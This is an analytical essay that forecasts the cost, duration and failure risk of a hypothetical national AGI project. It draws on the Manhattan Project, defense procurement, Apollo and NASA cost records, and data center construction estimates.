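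The MAUD committee also thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The United States dropped its first bomb in August 1945, so the work took 49 months instead of the planned 29, a schedule overrun of 69%. Much of the delay came before the main work began. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942, when the project also got top priority for supplies. The project took just under three years from then.

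Roosevelt's officials could keep funding the Manhattan Project through a 400% cost overrun, which would end most projects, partly because few people knew about the project and partly because it was small next to the war. Ord puts total spending up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, equal to nine days of American war spending. The example project's planned $100 billion a year would be about a tenth of the US defense budget, and a 400% overrun would raise that to about half. Congress would notice spending on that scale and might well cancel the project.

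### Several routes at once

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the type that a simple bomb needs. The two are chemically identical, so separating them takes an enormous amount of work. A nuclear reactor can instead turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which is easier to separate but much harder to detonate. The project's leaders didn't know which approach would work in time, so they paid for both, and for several ways of separating uranium.

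The gaseous diffusion plant took 26% of the Manhattan Project's budget, the electromagnetic plant 24% and the main plutonium plant 20%. A thermal diffusion plant took another 1%. It could not enrich uranium far enough for a weapon, but late in the war engineers realized they could use it as the first stage and feed its output to the other plants. The project abandoned centrifuges, but small teams got them working after the war, and they turned out to be about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

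Ord lays out the whole effort as a diagram of steps that were all necessary and steps where any one of several would do. The same structure gives a formula for the chance of success. If a project needs steps A and B, and then either route C or route D, and these succeed or fail independently, then:

P(success) = a × b × [1 − (1 − c) × (1 − d)]

Suppose a project needs A, B and at least one working route. A and B each have a 90% chance of working, and each route has a 50% chance. Adding a second route raises the project's chance of success from 41% to 61%, but requires a second set of factories.

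The uranium and plutonium bombs were nearly independent routes to a weapon, because they used different materials, plants and detonation methods. The project finished them at almost the same time, and the United States dropped them three days apart. An AGI project would gain less from parallel routes if they all depended on training similar large neural networks, since a flaw in that approach could make them all fail.

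### What physicists knew in 1942

The most important difference between the Manhattan Project and a national AGI project is probably how much science remained to be done at the start. Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the hard scientific work was over before the Manhattan Project started. Otto Hahn had discovered fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had worked out the basic theory within weeks. By April 1939 a French team had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in February 1940 that a bomb might need only "a pound or two" of uranium-235, and American chemists isolated plutonium early in 1941.

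Martin and Halina said in 2019 that almost no new nuclear physics was needed after 1942, whereas AI researchers still lacked even a basic understanding of how animals reason flexibly. This comparison assumes that builders must understand intelligence before they can produce it. The progress of large trained models since then has made that assumption doubtful.

They are right about the physics but make the rest sound easier than it was. The Manhattan Project discovered only partway through that reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity that would make a simple bomb fizzle. Its scientists then had to develop implosion, in which shaped explosives crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Ord doubts that they could have done this in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He adds that if the project's leaders had foreseen the problem, they might have given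 up on plutonium.

About 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget went to research and development, half of it to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Ord distinguishes between progress that depends on the insight of a few talented people and progress that comes from large amounts of money and labor. Elite scientists were scarce, and no country could have trained many more before the war ended, whatever its budget.

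### The runway condition

Levin and Maas argue from this history that a crash program can work only once a technology is on the "runway", meaning that researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and formulated the remaining questions well enough for a massively funded engineering project to answer them. Before then, more money does little to speed up progress. The United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the work. By 1942, there were separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that different teams could tackle at the same time.

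They call this divisibility the problem's "surface area". A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, captures much of the idea:

time = s + d ÷ k

Here s is the years of work that must happen in sequence, d is the years of work that can be divided among teams, and k is how many times as large the new effort is as the old one. A tenfold increase in resources cuts a ten-year project to 1.9 years if one year is sequential and nine are divisible, but only to 6.4 years if six are sequential and four are divisible.

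In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the field was most likely approaching the runway to AGI but had not reached it. They allowed that it might already be there, if making existing models larger was enough, or that there might be no runway at all, if AGI depended on one last cheap idea that nobody could schedule. Their evidence included the behavior of labs and investors. No AI lab had funding of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. If anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach, those companies should have been investing far more.

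That sign has since reversed. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, and two months later OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round. Levin and Maas had also noted that almost no leading lab or researcher claimed to have a full roadmap to AGI, but in January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

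By their own reasoning, this is evidence that we are closer to the runway or already on it. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because much of the money pays for running products that customers already use. Investors can also be wrong, as the US military's research agency was when it funded the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s. The public record still shows no government sprint toward AGI, which was the third sign they looked for.

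The same spending weakens the case for a government project. Levin and Maas roughly defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they thought would be beyond the private sector. The United States spent more than 100 times as much on the bomb in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. The example project would spend $100 billion a year, less than the $125 billion a year planned for Stargate alone. If k is 2 rather than 100, the more favorable case above takes 5.5 years instead of just over one. A government could still speed up the work by pooling the companies' researchers and computers, but it could not repeat the 1942 jump in resources.

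### Success rates as the class widens

A reference class containing only the Manhattan Project has a success rate of 100%. Adding three other wartime crash programs lowers the rate to 75% if success means delivering a working system, or 50% if the weapon also has to affect the war. The American B-29 bomber cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, and entered combat in June 1944, less than four years after Boeing received a contract for prototypes. Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, worked and entered service in September 1944, but it did not change the course of the war. The German uranium project produced no bomb.

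The German failure shows how small errors can slow a research program. German scientists wrongly ruled out graphite for slowing neutrons in reactors because of a faulty measurement, perhaps caused by impure samples. This left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also arranged their uranium in layers and tried a more efficient lattice only in February 1945, weeks before Allied troops arrived. But Germany never funded a full production program, so its failure is weak evidence about how a well-funded project would fare.

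These four programs are famous, so choosing them selects on the outcome. Few people would think to include Habakkuk, a British plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice, which the Allies dropped after building a model on a Canadian lake.

Ord's comparison is less selective because it covers every major power that worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only the American program, with British help, produced one before the war ended. The Soviet Union followed in 1949 and Britain in 1952. The success rate is 20% with a wartime deadline and 60% without one.

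The widest class is all nuclear weapons programs. Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. At least ten others worked toward a weapon but never built one: Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia, Taiwan, South Korea, Brazil, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Scholars disagree about how serious an effort has to be to count as a program, and a looser definition would add more failures than successes.

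With so few cases, the raw rates exaggerate what the record shows. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so s successes in n attempts give an estimate of (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

| Reference class | Successes | Raw rate | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project alone | 1 of 1 | 100% | 67% |
| Four wartime crash programs | 3 of 4 | 75% | 67% |
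| Five wartime bomb programs, by the end of the war | 1 of 5 | 20% | 29% |
| The same five, with no deadline | 3 of 5 | 60% | 57% |
| Nuclear weapons programs since 1939 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% |

The 50% figure for all nuclear programs is a poor measure of technical difficulty because some programs ended for political reasons. Taiwan and South Korea stopped under American pressure, and Sweden decided that it was safer without a bomb. Neither reason would apply to a US project. However, every country that started after August 1945 knew that a bomb was possible, which Ord counts among the most important secrets of all. Their governments could therefore be confident that the spending would eventually produce a result. Nobody building toward AIR-10 would have that assurance unless a company had already reached it.

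Political backing for a weapons program is partly a result of its progress. The American effort got its large budget after British calculations showed that a bomb was practical, and Ord suggests that slow reactor work may have helped push the German effort down the list of priorities. Keeping only the programs that had full backing would better match the example project, which would start with $400 billion, but it would raise the success rate partly by selecting programs that had already made progress.

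### Modern defense procurement

A peacetime US AGI project might be run more like an ordinary weapons purchase than like the Manhattan Project. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews these purchases every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion.

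The 43 major programs that had already delivered a first usable capability took an average of 11 years from the start, and the 17 that had not yet delivered one were expected to take more than 12. GAO thinks even these expected dates are optimistic, because many programs have postponed tests and other steps without moving the final deadline. Australia's defense industry minister said in 2025 that the government had inherited at least 28 projects running a combined 97 years late, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That is an average of about three and a half years each, but it counts only the late projects.

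Costs usually rise as well. Of 72 major US programs with cost data, 46 reported increases since the previous year, totaling $122 billion, while 16 reported decreases and ten reported no change. Most of a total increase can come from a single program. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), cost estimates for 30 programs had risen by a combined $49.3 billion, and the Air Force's Sentinel nuclear missile accounted for 73% of that.

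These are changes over one year, so they don't give the overrun from approval to completion. The Oxford database does. In the table that Flyvbjerg and Gardner published in 2023, defense projects have a mean cost overrun of 53%. Some 21% of them ran at least 50% over budget, and the average overrun among those was 253%. The table gives no median, but its figures imply the average for the other 79%:

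(53 − 0.21 × 253) ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0%

About a fifth of the projects therefore account for the entire average overrun, while the rest came in, on average, close to budget. This looks better than defense procurement's reputation, partly because the baseline was set late. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes the book's warning that an earlier baseline, with inflation included, can make overruns several times higher.

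Data on finished projects can't be used to estimate how often the Pentagon cancels programs. GAO names three programs that were terminated or nearly terminated: a light tank, a frigate that the Navy cut from 20 ships to two, and the ground control system for GPS satellites, which had taken 13 years and cost more than $7 billion. Counting all three as cancellations, among roughly 75 to 104 programs, gives a rate of about 3% or 4% a year. At that rate, a project would have an 11% to 15% chance of cancellation over four years and about 30% to 40% over 12. One year of data is weak evidence for a rate, but this estimate does include failures.

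GAO blames much of the delay on starting with technology that isn't ready. Of 40 programs that entered a fast-track process between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies. Fast-track programs are supposed to finish within five years, but GAO found that some ended without producing anything the military could use. In Levin and Maas's terms, the programs that started with immature technologies had presumably not reached the runway when they began.

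### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Martin and Halina also doubted that any AI project would get money on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they put at about $30 billion in today's terms. Private companies have since exceeded that amount. They also stressed that Nazi persecution and the war had gathered an unusual share of the world's best physicists in one country and put them to work on one goal, whereas AI researchers are spread across competing companies. That is still true, so a government project would have to hire the researchers away, compel them to join, or work through their employers.

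The difference in goals matters more for forecasting. The first test explosion, in July 1945, made it clear that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. An expert panel's verdict on AIR-10 would be less clear-cut, and officials who needed a success could pressure the panel or announce success prematurely.

The fear of Germany, which Martin and Halina list as another difference, turned out to be based on a mistake. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites Manhattan Project scientists who later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. Urgency depends on what leaders believe about a rival, so an AGI project could feel urgent whether or not China was close behind, and that urgency could disappear suddenly if intelligence estimates changed.

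Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, objects to treating the Manhattan Project as a model of applied science. He stresses that about 80% of the money went to the sites that made bomb material, and that the project joined the military, industry and universities in a way that few later efforts resemble. Secrecy also allowed its purpose to shift from deterring a German bomb to using an atomic bomb against Japan. He thinks only a comparable threat to a nation's existence would justify another such project. The Manhattan Project still has some use as a precedent. If anything, its heavy spending on construction makes it more like an AGI project that spends most of its budget on data centers.

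Other critics compare the technologies themselves. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military tool, while AI has uses throughout the economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) acknowledges this difference but argues that critics overlook some ways the analogy is useful. Gibbons believes that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She points out that the heads of a few companies can decide to release a powerful model to the public, and that the harm may come later, from whoever uses it. Nuclear weapons are not released to the public in this way. The difference is a serious problem for policies copied from nuclear arms control, but it matters less for estimating a project's cost or duration.

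Ord accepts many of these differences. He wrote in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war, that AI was not a weapon, and that companies might do much of the work. He defends the bomb's development as a case study because historians know it in detail and because five countries attempted it at once, which comes close to a natural experiment. He compares it to another traveler's account of "a nearby land", which can warn of dangers but shouldn't be used as a map. Ord gives good reason to study the Manhattan Project when planning an AGI project, but he doesn't use its success as a base rate, and his argument wouldn't justify doing so.

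### What this class predicts for the example project

For cost, the Oxford defense figures are a better guide than the Manhattan Project because they come from many projects, most of which were accountable to a legislature. They imply a mean final cost of about $610 billion for the example project. The cost has roughly a four-in-five chance of staying below $600 billion, and it averages about $1.4 trillion in the remaining cases. An overrun like the Manhattan Project's would bring the total to $2 trillion, which is high even among those cases but possible.

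The schedule depends on which kind of weapons program the government can run. A crash program with top priority might take three or four years, as the bomb and the B-29 did, while normal procurement would take 11 or 12. Applying the MAUD committee's 69% schedule overrun to a four-year plan gives just under seven years, which is a reasonable central guess, although it is based on a single project.

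The chance that the project stops without reaching AIR-10 is the least certain figure. Leaving aside the wartime deadline, the Laplace estimates imply a failure rate of 33% to 50%, and the GAO cancellation rate gives about 20% to 25% over seven years. Programs can also fail without being cancelled, and most modern weapons programs rely on better-understood science than AIR-10 would, so about 40% seems fair. The estimate should be well above 40% if the runway is still some way off, and lower if the companies have already done for AI what the physicists had done for the bomb by 1942.

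## Space programs

The Metaculus question about a national AGI project refers to a "Manhattan/Apollo project". Apollo, the US program that landed astronauts on the Moon, is in some ways closer to the example project than the Manhattan Project is, because the government ran Apollo in public and would have to do the same with the example project. President Kennedy announced the goal and deadline to Congress in May 1961, Congress approved funding every year, and reporters watched the launches.

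The work was similar too. NASA was the only customer for a Moon landing, but it built little itself. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a history of the program's early years, reports that 80 to 90% of NASA's budget went to contractors and other outside suppliers, whose workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. NASA had to make all their parts work together. An AGI project would likewise have to combine chips, power plants, data centers, training software and security from many suppliers.

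### Early estimates of Apollo's cost

In the months before Kennedy's speech, official estimates for a Moon landing ranged from $7 billion to $46 billion, according to documents described in Logsdon's *Project Apollo*. In December 1960 a White House science panel put the Apollo spacecraft program at $8 billion and a landing at another $26 billion to $38 billion, which President Eisenhower thought was far too much. In February 1961 a NASA working group under the engineer George Low estimated $7 billion in total. In April NASA's deputy head told Kennedy that a crash program might cost as much as $40 billion.

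The lowest estimate came from Low's group, which allowed $3 billion for spacecraft and $4 billion for rockets. Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager at the time, later wrote in *Project Apollo* (2005) that the estimate was so low because it left out the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practiced for the lunar missions, and allowed far too little for facilities and operations.

Apollo's official cost estimate was about $20 billion, and James Webb, the head of NASA, seems to have largely made it up. According to *NASA's Joint Confidence Level Paradox* (Butts and Linton, 2009), as quoted by The Strategist, managers padded a $7 billion estimate to between $10 billion and $12 billion. Within hours of seeing that figure, Webb raised it to $20 billion and sent it to Vice President Johnson, calling the increase an "administrator's discount" on NASA's ability to predict costs. *Costs of Apollo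 and the Shuttle Program* gives another version, taken from a book about Webb, in which the estimate rose from $10 billion to $13 billion and Webb then told Congress "upwards of $20 billion". In that version, he complained that his staff had assumed everything would work every time.

Apollo's final cost is also less certain than one might expect. NASA told Congress in 1973 that it was $25.4 billion. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, rebuilt the total from old budget documents and got $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Of the $25.8 billion, $5.2 billion went on ground facilities, salaries and overhead. (People who say that Apollo cost about $20 billion are usually leaving this out, which makes Webb's estimate look almost perfect.)

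### How Webb's margin changes the overrun

Apollo was either a disaster or a bargain, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline, in dollars of the day | Overrun at a final cost of $25.8 billion |
|---|---|
| Low's group, $7 billion | 269% |
| After padding by managers, $10–12 billion | 115–158% |
| Webb's figure, $20 billion | 29% |
| Science panel's lower total, $34 billion | −24% |

Webb's figure is the right baseline for comparison with the example project because it was the estimate decision-makers had when they committed to the goal. Some of the 29% overrun was inflation. Consumer prices rose about 8% between 1961 and 1966, when spending was near its peak, and adjusting for that reduces the overrun to roughly 19%.

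The size of the overrun also depends on when the project is counted as finished. The $25.8 billion paid for six landings, the last in December 1972. The yearly figures in *How Much Did The Apollo Program Cost?* show that NASA had committed about $21.8 billion by the end of June 1969, three weeks before the first landing. If the project's goal was to land one crew and bring it home, as Kennedy had said, it ran only 9% over Webb's figure, even before adjusting for inflation.

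Apollo's 19% overrun doesn't show that NASA's engineers were good at forecasting, because Webb added 67 to 100% to their managers' estimate. This was a crude version of the uplift that British transport planners now use. It moved most of the overspending into the baseline, where nobody counts it as an overrun, without making Apollo any cheaper. A forecaster who applies the 19% to a new project is therefore assuming that someone has already added a similar margin to its budget.

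Apollo's public deadline included a margin. NASA thought a first landing attempt was possible in 1967 with an accelerated effort, and a draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing that year. NASA administrator James Webb asked the White House to change it, and they settled on "before this decade is out". The landing came in July 1969, about five months before Kennedy's deadline. Counting from May 1961, it took 24% longer than the original target of the end of 1967 allowed.

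### NASA's cost record since

Apollo is one project, and people remember it because it worked. Prince and Smart's *Being Certain About Uncertainty* analyzes 133 projects, most of them NASA's. Mean cost growth was 56.2% and the median was 35.1%, with results ranging from 26.8% under the estimate to 498.3% over. Seventeen projects cost no more than planned, and 18 at least doubled in cost.

Prince and Smart measured growth from the System Requirements Review, when NASA settles what a project has to do. NASA sets its official baseline later, after the preliminary design. Thirteen recent missions overran by an average of 23.9% from the early review but came in 2.7% under the official baseline. These missions had also used a newer method of estimating cost and schedule risk together, so NASA may be improving. To test this, Prince and Smart drew 13 projects at random from the older data a million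 times. Only 3.8% of the draws had average growth of 23.9% or less, but they thought the sample was too small to settle the matter.

In the projects studied, percentage overrun was not correlated with project size. That is mildly reassuring for applying these percentages to a $400 billion project, but it is still a large extrapolation, because NASA's whole current portfolio of major projects has an estimated cost of at least $70 billion.

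The Oxford database gives a similar average, with a mean cost overrun of 60% for aerospace projects. Some 42% of them ran at least 50% over, and the average overrun among those was 119%. This implies an average for the rest of about 17%:

(60 − 0.42 × 119) ÷ 0.58 ≈ 17%

Moderate overruns are therefore much more common in aerospace than in defense.

### Why a bell curve does not fit

A bell curve with the NASA data's mean and standard deviation (82.5 points) would put about a quarter of projects below their estimates, but only about an eighth were. The same curve would produce an overrun of 498% about once in 20 million projects, but one of the 133 projects in the data had an overrun that large.

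Prince and Smart next tried a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of cost follows a bell curve. This shape is expected if each setback adds a percentage to the project's current cost, because setbacks then multiply instead of adding up, which produces a long right tail. The lognormal fitted most of the data well but underestimated how often extreme overruns occur. They therefore kept it for the lower 80% of projects and used a Pareto curve, which has a fatter tail, for the top 20%.

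| Cost growth above | Chance on the lognormal curve | Chance with the Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 14% |
| 250% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| 500% | 0.056% | 1.6% |
| 1,000% | 0.001% | 0.6% |

A simple formula comes close to the figures in the last column:

P(overrun > x) ≈ (1 ÷ 7) × x^(−1.33)

Here x is the overrun as a multiple of the baseline, so x = 1 means 100%. An overrun twice as large is about 2.5 times less likely, at any size. On the lognormal curve, a 1,000% overrun is more than 50 times less likely than a 500% overrun.

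It is uncertain how fat the tail is. *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk* (Smart 2012) examined an earlier set of NASA missions, 2% of which had cost growth above 180%. The Pareto curve predicted 3.1%, the lognormal 1.0% and the bell curve 0.1%. But in a later study of 289 projects, Smart found that the lognormal fitted the tail better than a power law.

Prince and Smart suggest that cost overruns have a Pareto tail only when a project has extremely high priority and uses cutting-edge technology. A government can usually cancel an ordinary project or cut it back when costs rise too far, which limits the largest overruns. It will be reluctant to cancel a project of extremely high priority, and if the technology is also cutting-edge, it can't do much to make the work cheaper. Prince and Smart count Apollo among the programs that kept their funding despite rising costs. This is a hypothesis, but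 a national AGI project would plainly meet both conditions.

In 1996, when planning for the James Webb Space Telescope began, NASA's leaders told Prince and other staff to show how the agency could build it for $1 billion, though its smaller and simpler predecessor, the Hubble telescope, had cost over $3.3 billion in 1996 dollars. The staff did so and called their costs "realistic and conservative". By the time Prince and Smart wrote their paper, the telescope's costs had grown by about 550%, more than those of any other project in their data. (The paper prints 5.5%, evidently meaning 5.5 times.) The Pareto tail gives odds of 1 in 70 for growth on that scale, and the lognormal gives 1 in 2,940. The telescope launched in December 2021.

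Such cases are hard to identify in advance from the plan. Prince and Smart built a statistical model to do this, using each project's initial cost, schedule, complexity and a few other features. The model correctly flagged seven of the 17 projects whose costs had more than doubled, and wrongly flagged 11 others. For the telescope, though, looking up what Hubble had cost would have been enough to foresee the overrun.

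### NASA's current projects

The most recent figures look better. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of NASA's major projects, covers 18 that were in development. Their cost overruns against their baselines totaled nearly $4.7 billion, and their delays totaled 14 years, or about nine months per project. Only two reported further delays in the past year, of one month each.

As in the older data, a few projects accounted for most of the overruns and delays. The Orion crew capsule accounted for almost three-quarters of the overruns. It was three years late and about $3.5 billion, or roughly 50%, over its development baseline of $6.8 billion. An experimental quiet supersonic aircraft and a radar satellite built with India were a combined six and a half years late. The other 15 projects were therefore less than four months late on average. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports a similar pattern since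 2009, with three of 53 projects accounting for almost half of all overruns.

These numbers make NASA's record look somewhat better than it is. NASA sets its official baselines late, some of the projects had only just entered development, and the agency was reconsidering the cost or schedule of five projects linked to Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon. Orion's overrun will also drop out of next year's total, because the capsule has now flown with a crew.

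The 2026 review is more useful on cancellation. Of NASA's 36 major projects, including those still in planning, the agency canceled one and stopped or announced it was pausing seven others. The White House had proposed canceling 19, but Congress largely maintained the agency's funding.

### How well an AGI project fits this class

Apollo needed enormous engineering but little new science. Low's group reported that "no invention or breakthrough" was necessary for safe flight to the Moon, and work on the largest engine was already under way. NASA still lacked a rocket about ten times more powerful than the Soviet ones of the day and a decision on how to use it. In Levin and Maas's terms, the Moon landing was on the runway in 1961. Nobody can say that of AIR-10 with the same confidence, so Apollo's overrun is probably too low an estimate for the research part of an AGI project.

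Apollo also had a clear finish line, as the Manhattan Project did and AIR-10 would not. Even so, Kennedy and Webb disagreed about the goal. In November 1962 Kennedy asked Webb whether the landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said no, the priority was preeminence in space. Unlike a landing, preeminence had no test that would settle whether NASA had achieved it. An AGI project whose leaders thought of its purpose as "leadership in AI" could spend money indefinitely without anyone being able to say that it was late.

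Space programs most resemble an AGI project in integration and testing. In both, many suppliers build parts that depend on one another, and a fault in one part can hold up all the rest. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three Apollo astronauts. AI developers have an advantage because they can try ideas on small models and rerun failed experiments, whereas a rocket that explodes has to be replaced. But the largest training runs are so expensive that a project could afford only a few, and those would be more like launches.

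The single customer is a limited similarity, because a national AGI project could lose the race to its own contractors and would compete with them for chips and researchers. NASA did not face that risk, since no company was going to land people on the Moon in the 1960s.

The space program is a fairly encouraging financial precedent. Apollo's funding peaked at roughly $42 billion a year in today's dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, less than half of the $100 billion a year that the example project would spend. But NASA took 5.3% of the federal budget in 1965, while the example project would take about 1.4% of today's. Congress has therefore sustained a larger commitment before, relative to the budget, at least while it believed it was in a race.

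### What this class predicts for the example project

The record gives only a rough idea of the chance that the project stops short of AIR-10. Two countries tried to land people on the Moon in the 1960s and one succeeded, which gives a Laplace estimate of 50%. NASA halted or paused about a fifth of its major projects in the latest review, but that was an exceptional year. If the ordinary rate is 5 to 10% a year, which is a guess, the chance of stopping over five years is 23 to 41%. A chance of about a third seems reasonable for stopping due to politics and budgets alone, and the unsolved science should raise it.

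If the example project overran its four-year schedule by 24%, as Apollo did against its 1967 target, it would take about five years. Adding the nine-month average delay of NASA's current projects gives almost the same result. A delay like any of the three worst in that group, each around three years or more, would extend the project to about seven years or more. Prince and Smart's data cover only cost, so they don't help estimate delays.

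The cost forecast depends on whether the $400 billion already includes a margin like Webb's. If it does, Apollo alone implies a final cost of about $480 billion after inflation. If it is an engineers' estimate like Apollo's $7 billion, Apollo implies about $1.4 trillion. The full dataset is a safer basis. It gives a median of $540 billion and a mean of $625 billion, which is close to the $640 billion implied by the Oxford aerospace average. With the Pareto tail, the cost has a one-in-seven chance of exceeding $800 billion and a one-in-25 chance of exceeding $1.4 trillion.

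## Infrastructure construction

Most of a national AGI project's money would probably buy data centers, chips and electricity. Judged by its spending, the example project is mainly a very large construction program, and forecasters have much better records of construction projects than of bomb programs or Moon landings. Power stations are probably the most similar projects with a long record. Their builders buy the same turbines and transformers as data center developers, and often need permits from the same regulators.

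### What a frontier data center costs

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt (GW) of server power, with about $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, labor, the building, and its electrical and cooling equipment. Because cooling and other overheads also use power, the cost per gigawatt of the site's total power is lower, closer to $30 billion.

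Later estimates are similar. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) describes Epoch AI's model of the Colossus campus in Memphis, which estimates a cost of $48.7 billion for 1.29 GW of server power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a higher figure for sites with Nvidia's newer chips. Google's spending is split similarly between computers and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company as saying that servers and networking took about 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026, and data centers 35%.

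Power equipment is a small part of the cost of building a data center. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* includes a breakdown by the bank Bernstein, in which generators and turbines take about 6% of the budget and transformers about 5%. Electricity is also cheap relative to the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data center costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, and its assumptions about prices and usage imply that electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that. If a project could get enough power, paying twice as much for it would raise the annual cost by only about 7%.

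### What a Manhattan or Apollo budget would buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, asked how large a training run a national project could afford. They gave it the share of US GDP that NASA had at Apollo's peak, 0.8%, or $244 billion a year for three years. Their calculation was:

operations = h × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × p × t × u × 2

Here h is the share of the money that buys hardware, assumed to be 0.8. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. The starting rate, p, is 22 billion operations per second per dollar. The training run lasts 100 days, so t is 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, so u is 0.4. The final 2 accounts for chips running twice as fast with less precise numbers. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 5,700 times as many as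 GPT-4's training took. Spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at half the share of GDP, would buy half as many operations.

The hardware share now looks too high. Epoch AI's cost breakdown and Google's accounts both suggest it is about two-thirds, which lowers the answer to 1.0 × 10²⁹.

Berg and Ho's headline number also holds up well against real sites. At $30 billion per gigawatt, three years of Apollo-sized spending ($732 billion) would build about 24 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas will have 1.2 GW and the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips. At that density, 24 GW would hold 20 million H100 equivalents, and running them for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed would give 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations. The chips Epoch AI expects at sites opening in 2028 should provide more than twice as much computing per gigawatt.

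Their estimate of the power was too low. They also projected Nvidia's sales, which gave 27 million H100 equivalents, and calculated that these would need 7.4 GW. They thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this, especially if the government used the Defense Production Act to get equipment ahead of other buyers. But the seven Stargate sites will need over 9 GW for about 20 million H100 equivalents, which scales to roughly 12 GW for 27 million. Reaching 27 million with the chips now at Abilene would take 32 GW. Part of the gap probably comes from assuming 40% utilization in the power calculation. That is a reasonable assumption for how much arithmetic the chips do, but chips waiting for data still draw electricity, and Epoch AI's later cost model assumes 71%.

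Berg and Ho acknowledged other weaknesses. A sudden government order for chips could raise their price, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and more money does little to shorten the test runs.

### Company spending in 2026

In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their combined capital investments that year to total $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies were spending in one year what Berg and Ho had allotted to an Apollo-sized project over three years. The example project's $100 billion a year is about a seventh of that total, and less than the $135 billion to $145 billion expected by Meta, the smallest spender of the four. Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

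These totals are somewhat too high for the comparison. They cover the whole world and include Amazon's warehouses and the computers that serve customers, whereas a national project could use nearly all of its machines for research and training.

Suppose that 80% of the example project's budget, or $320 billion, goes on data centers and power, leaving $80 billion for research, software, staff and security. The $320 billion would build about 11 GW of capacity, enough for a training run of about 6 × 10²⁸ operations with Abilene's chips. A single site of that size would have nearly 12 times the computing power of Meta's Prometheus, the largest single data center in May 2026, which Epoch AI put at 760,000 H100 equivalents. In practice, the government would almost certainly spread the capacity over several sites.

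Taking over existing machines might be quicker than building new ones. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the country's AI computing under one organization would give the largest project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have, without any new construction. If the government did that, a forecaster would learn little from the record of building projects, and the main uncertainties would be legal and political.

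### Nuclear plants and solar farms

Nine out of ten projects costing a billion dollars or more run over budget, according to Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*. The size of the overrun depends heavily on what people are building. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* gives these averages from the Oxford database:

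| Project type | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel power | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

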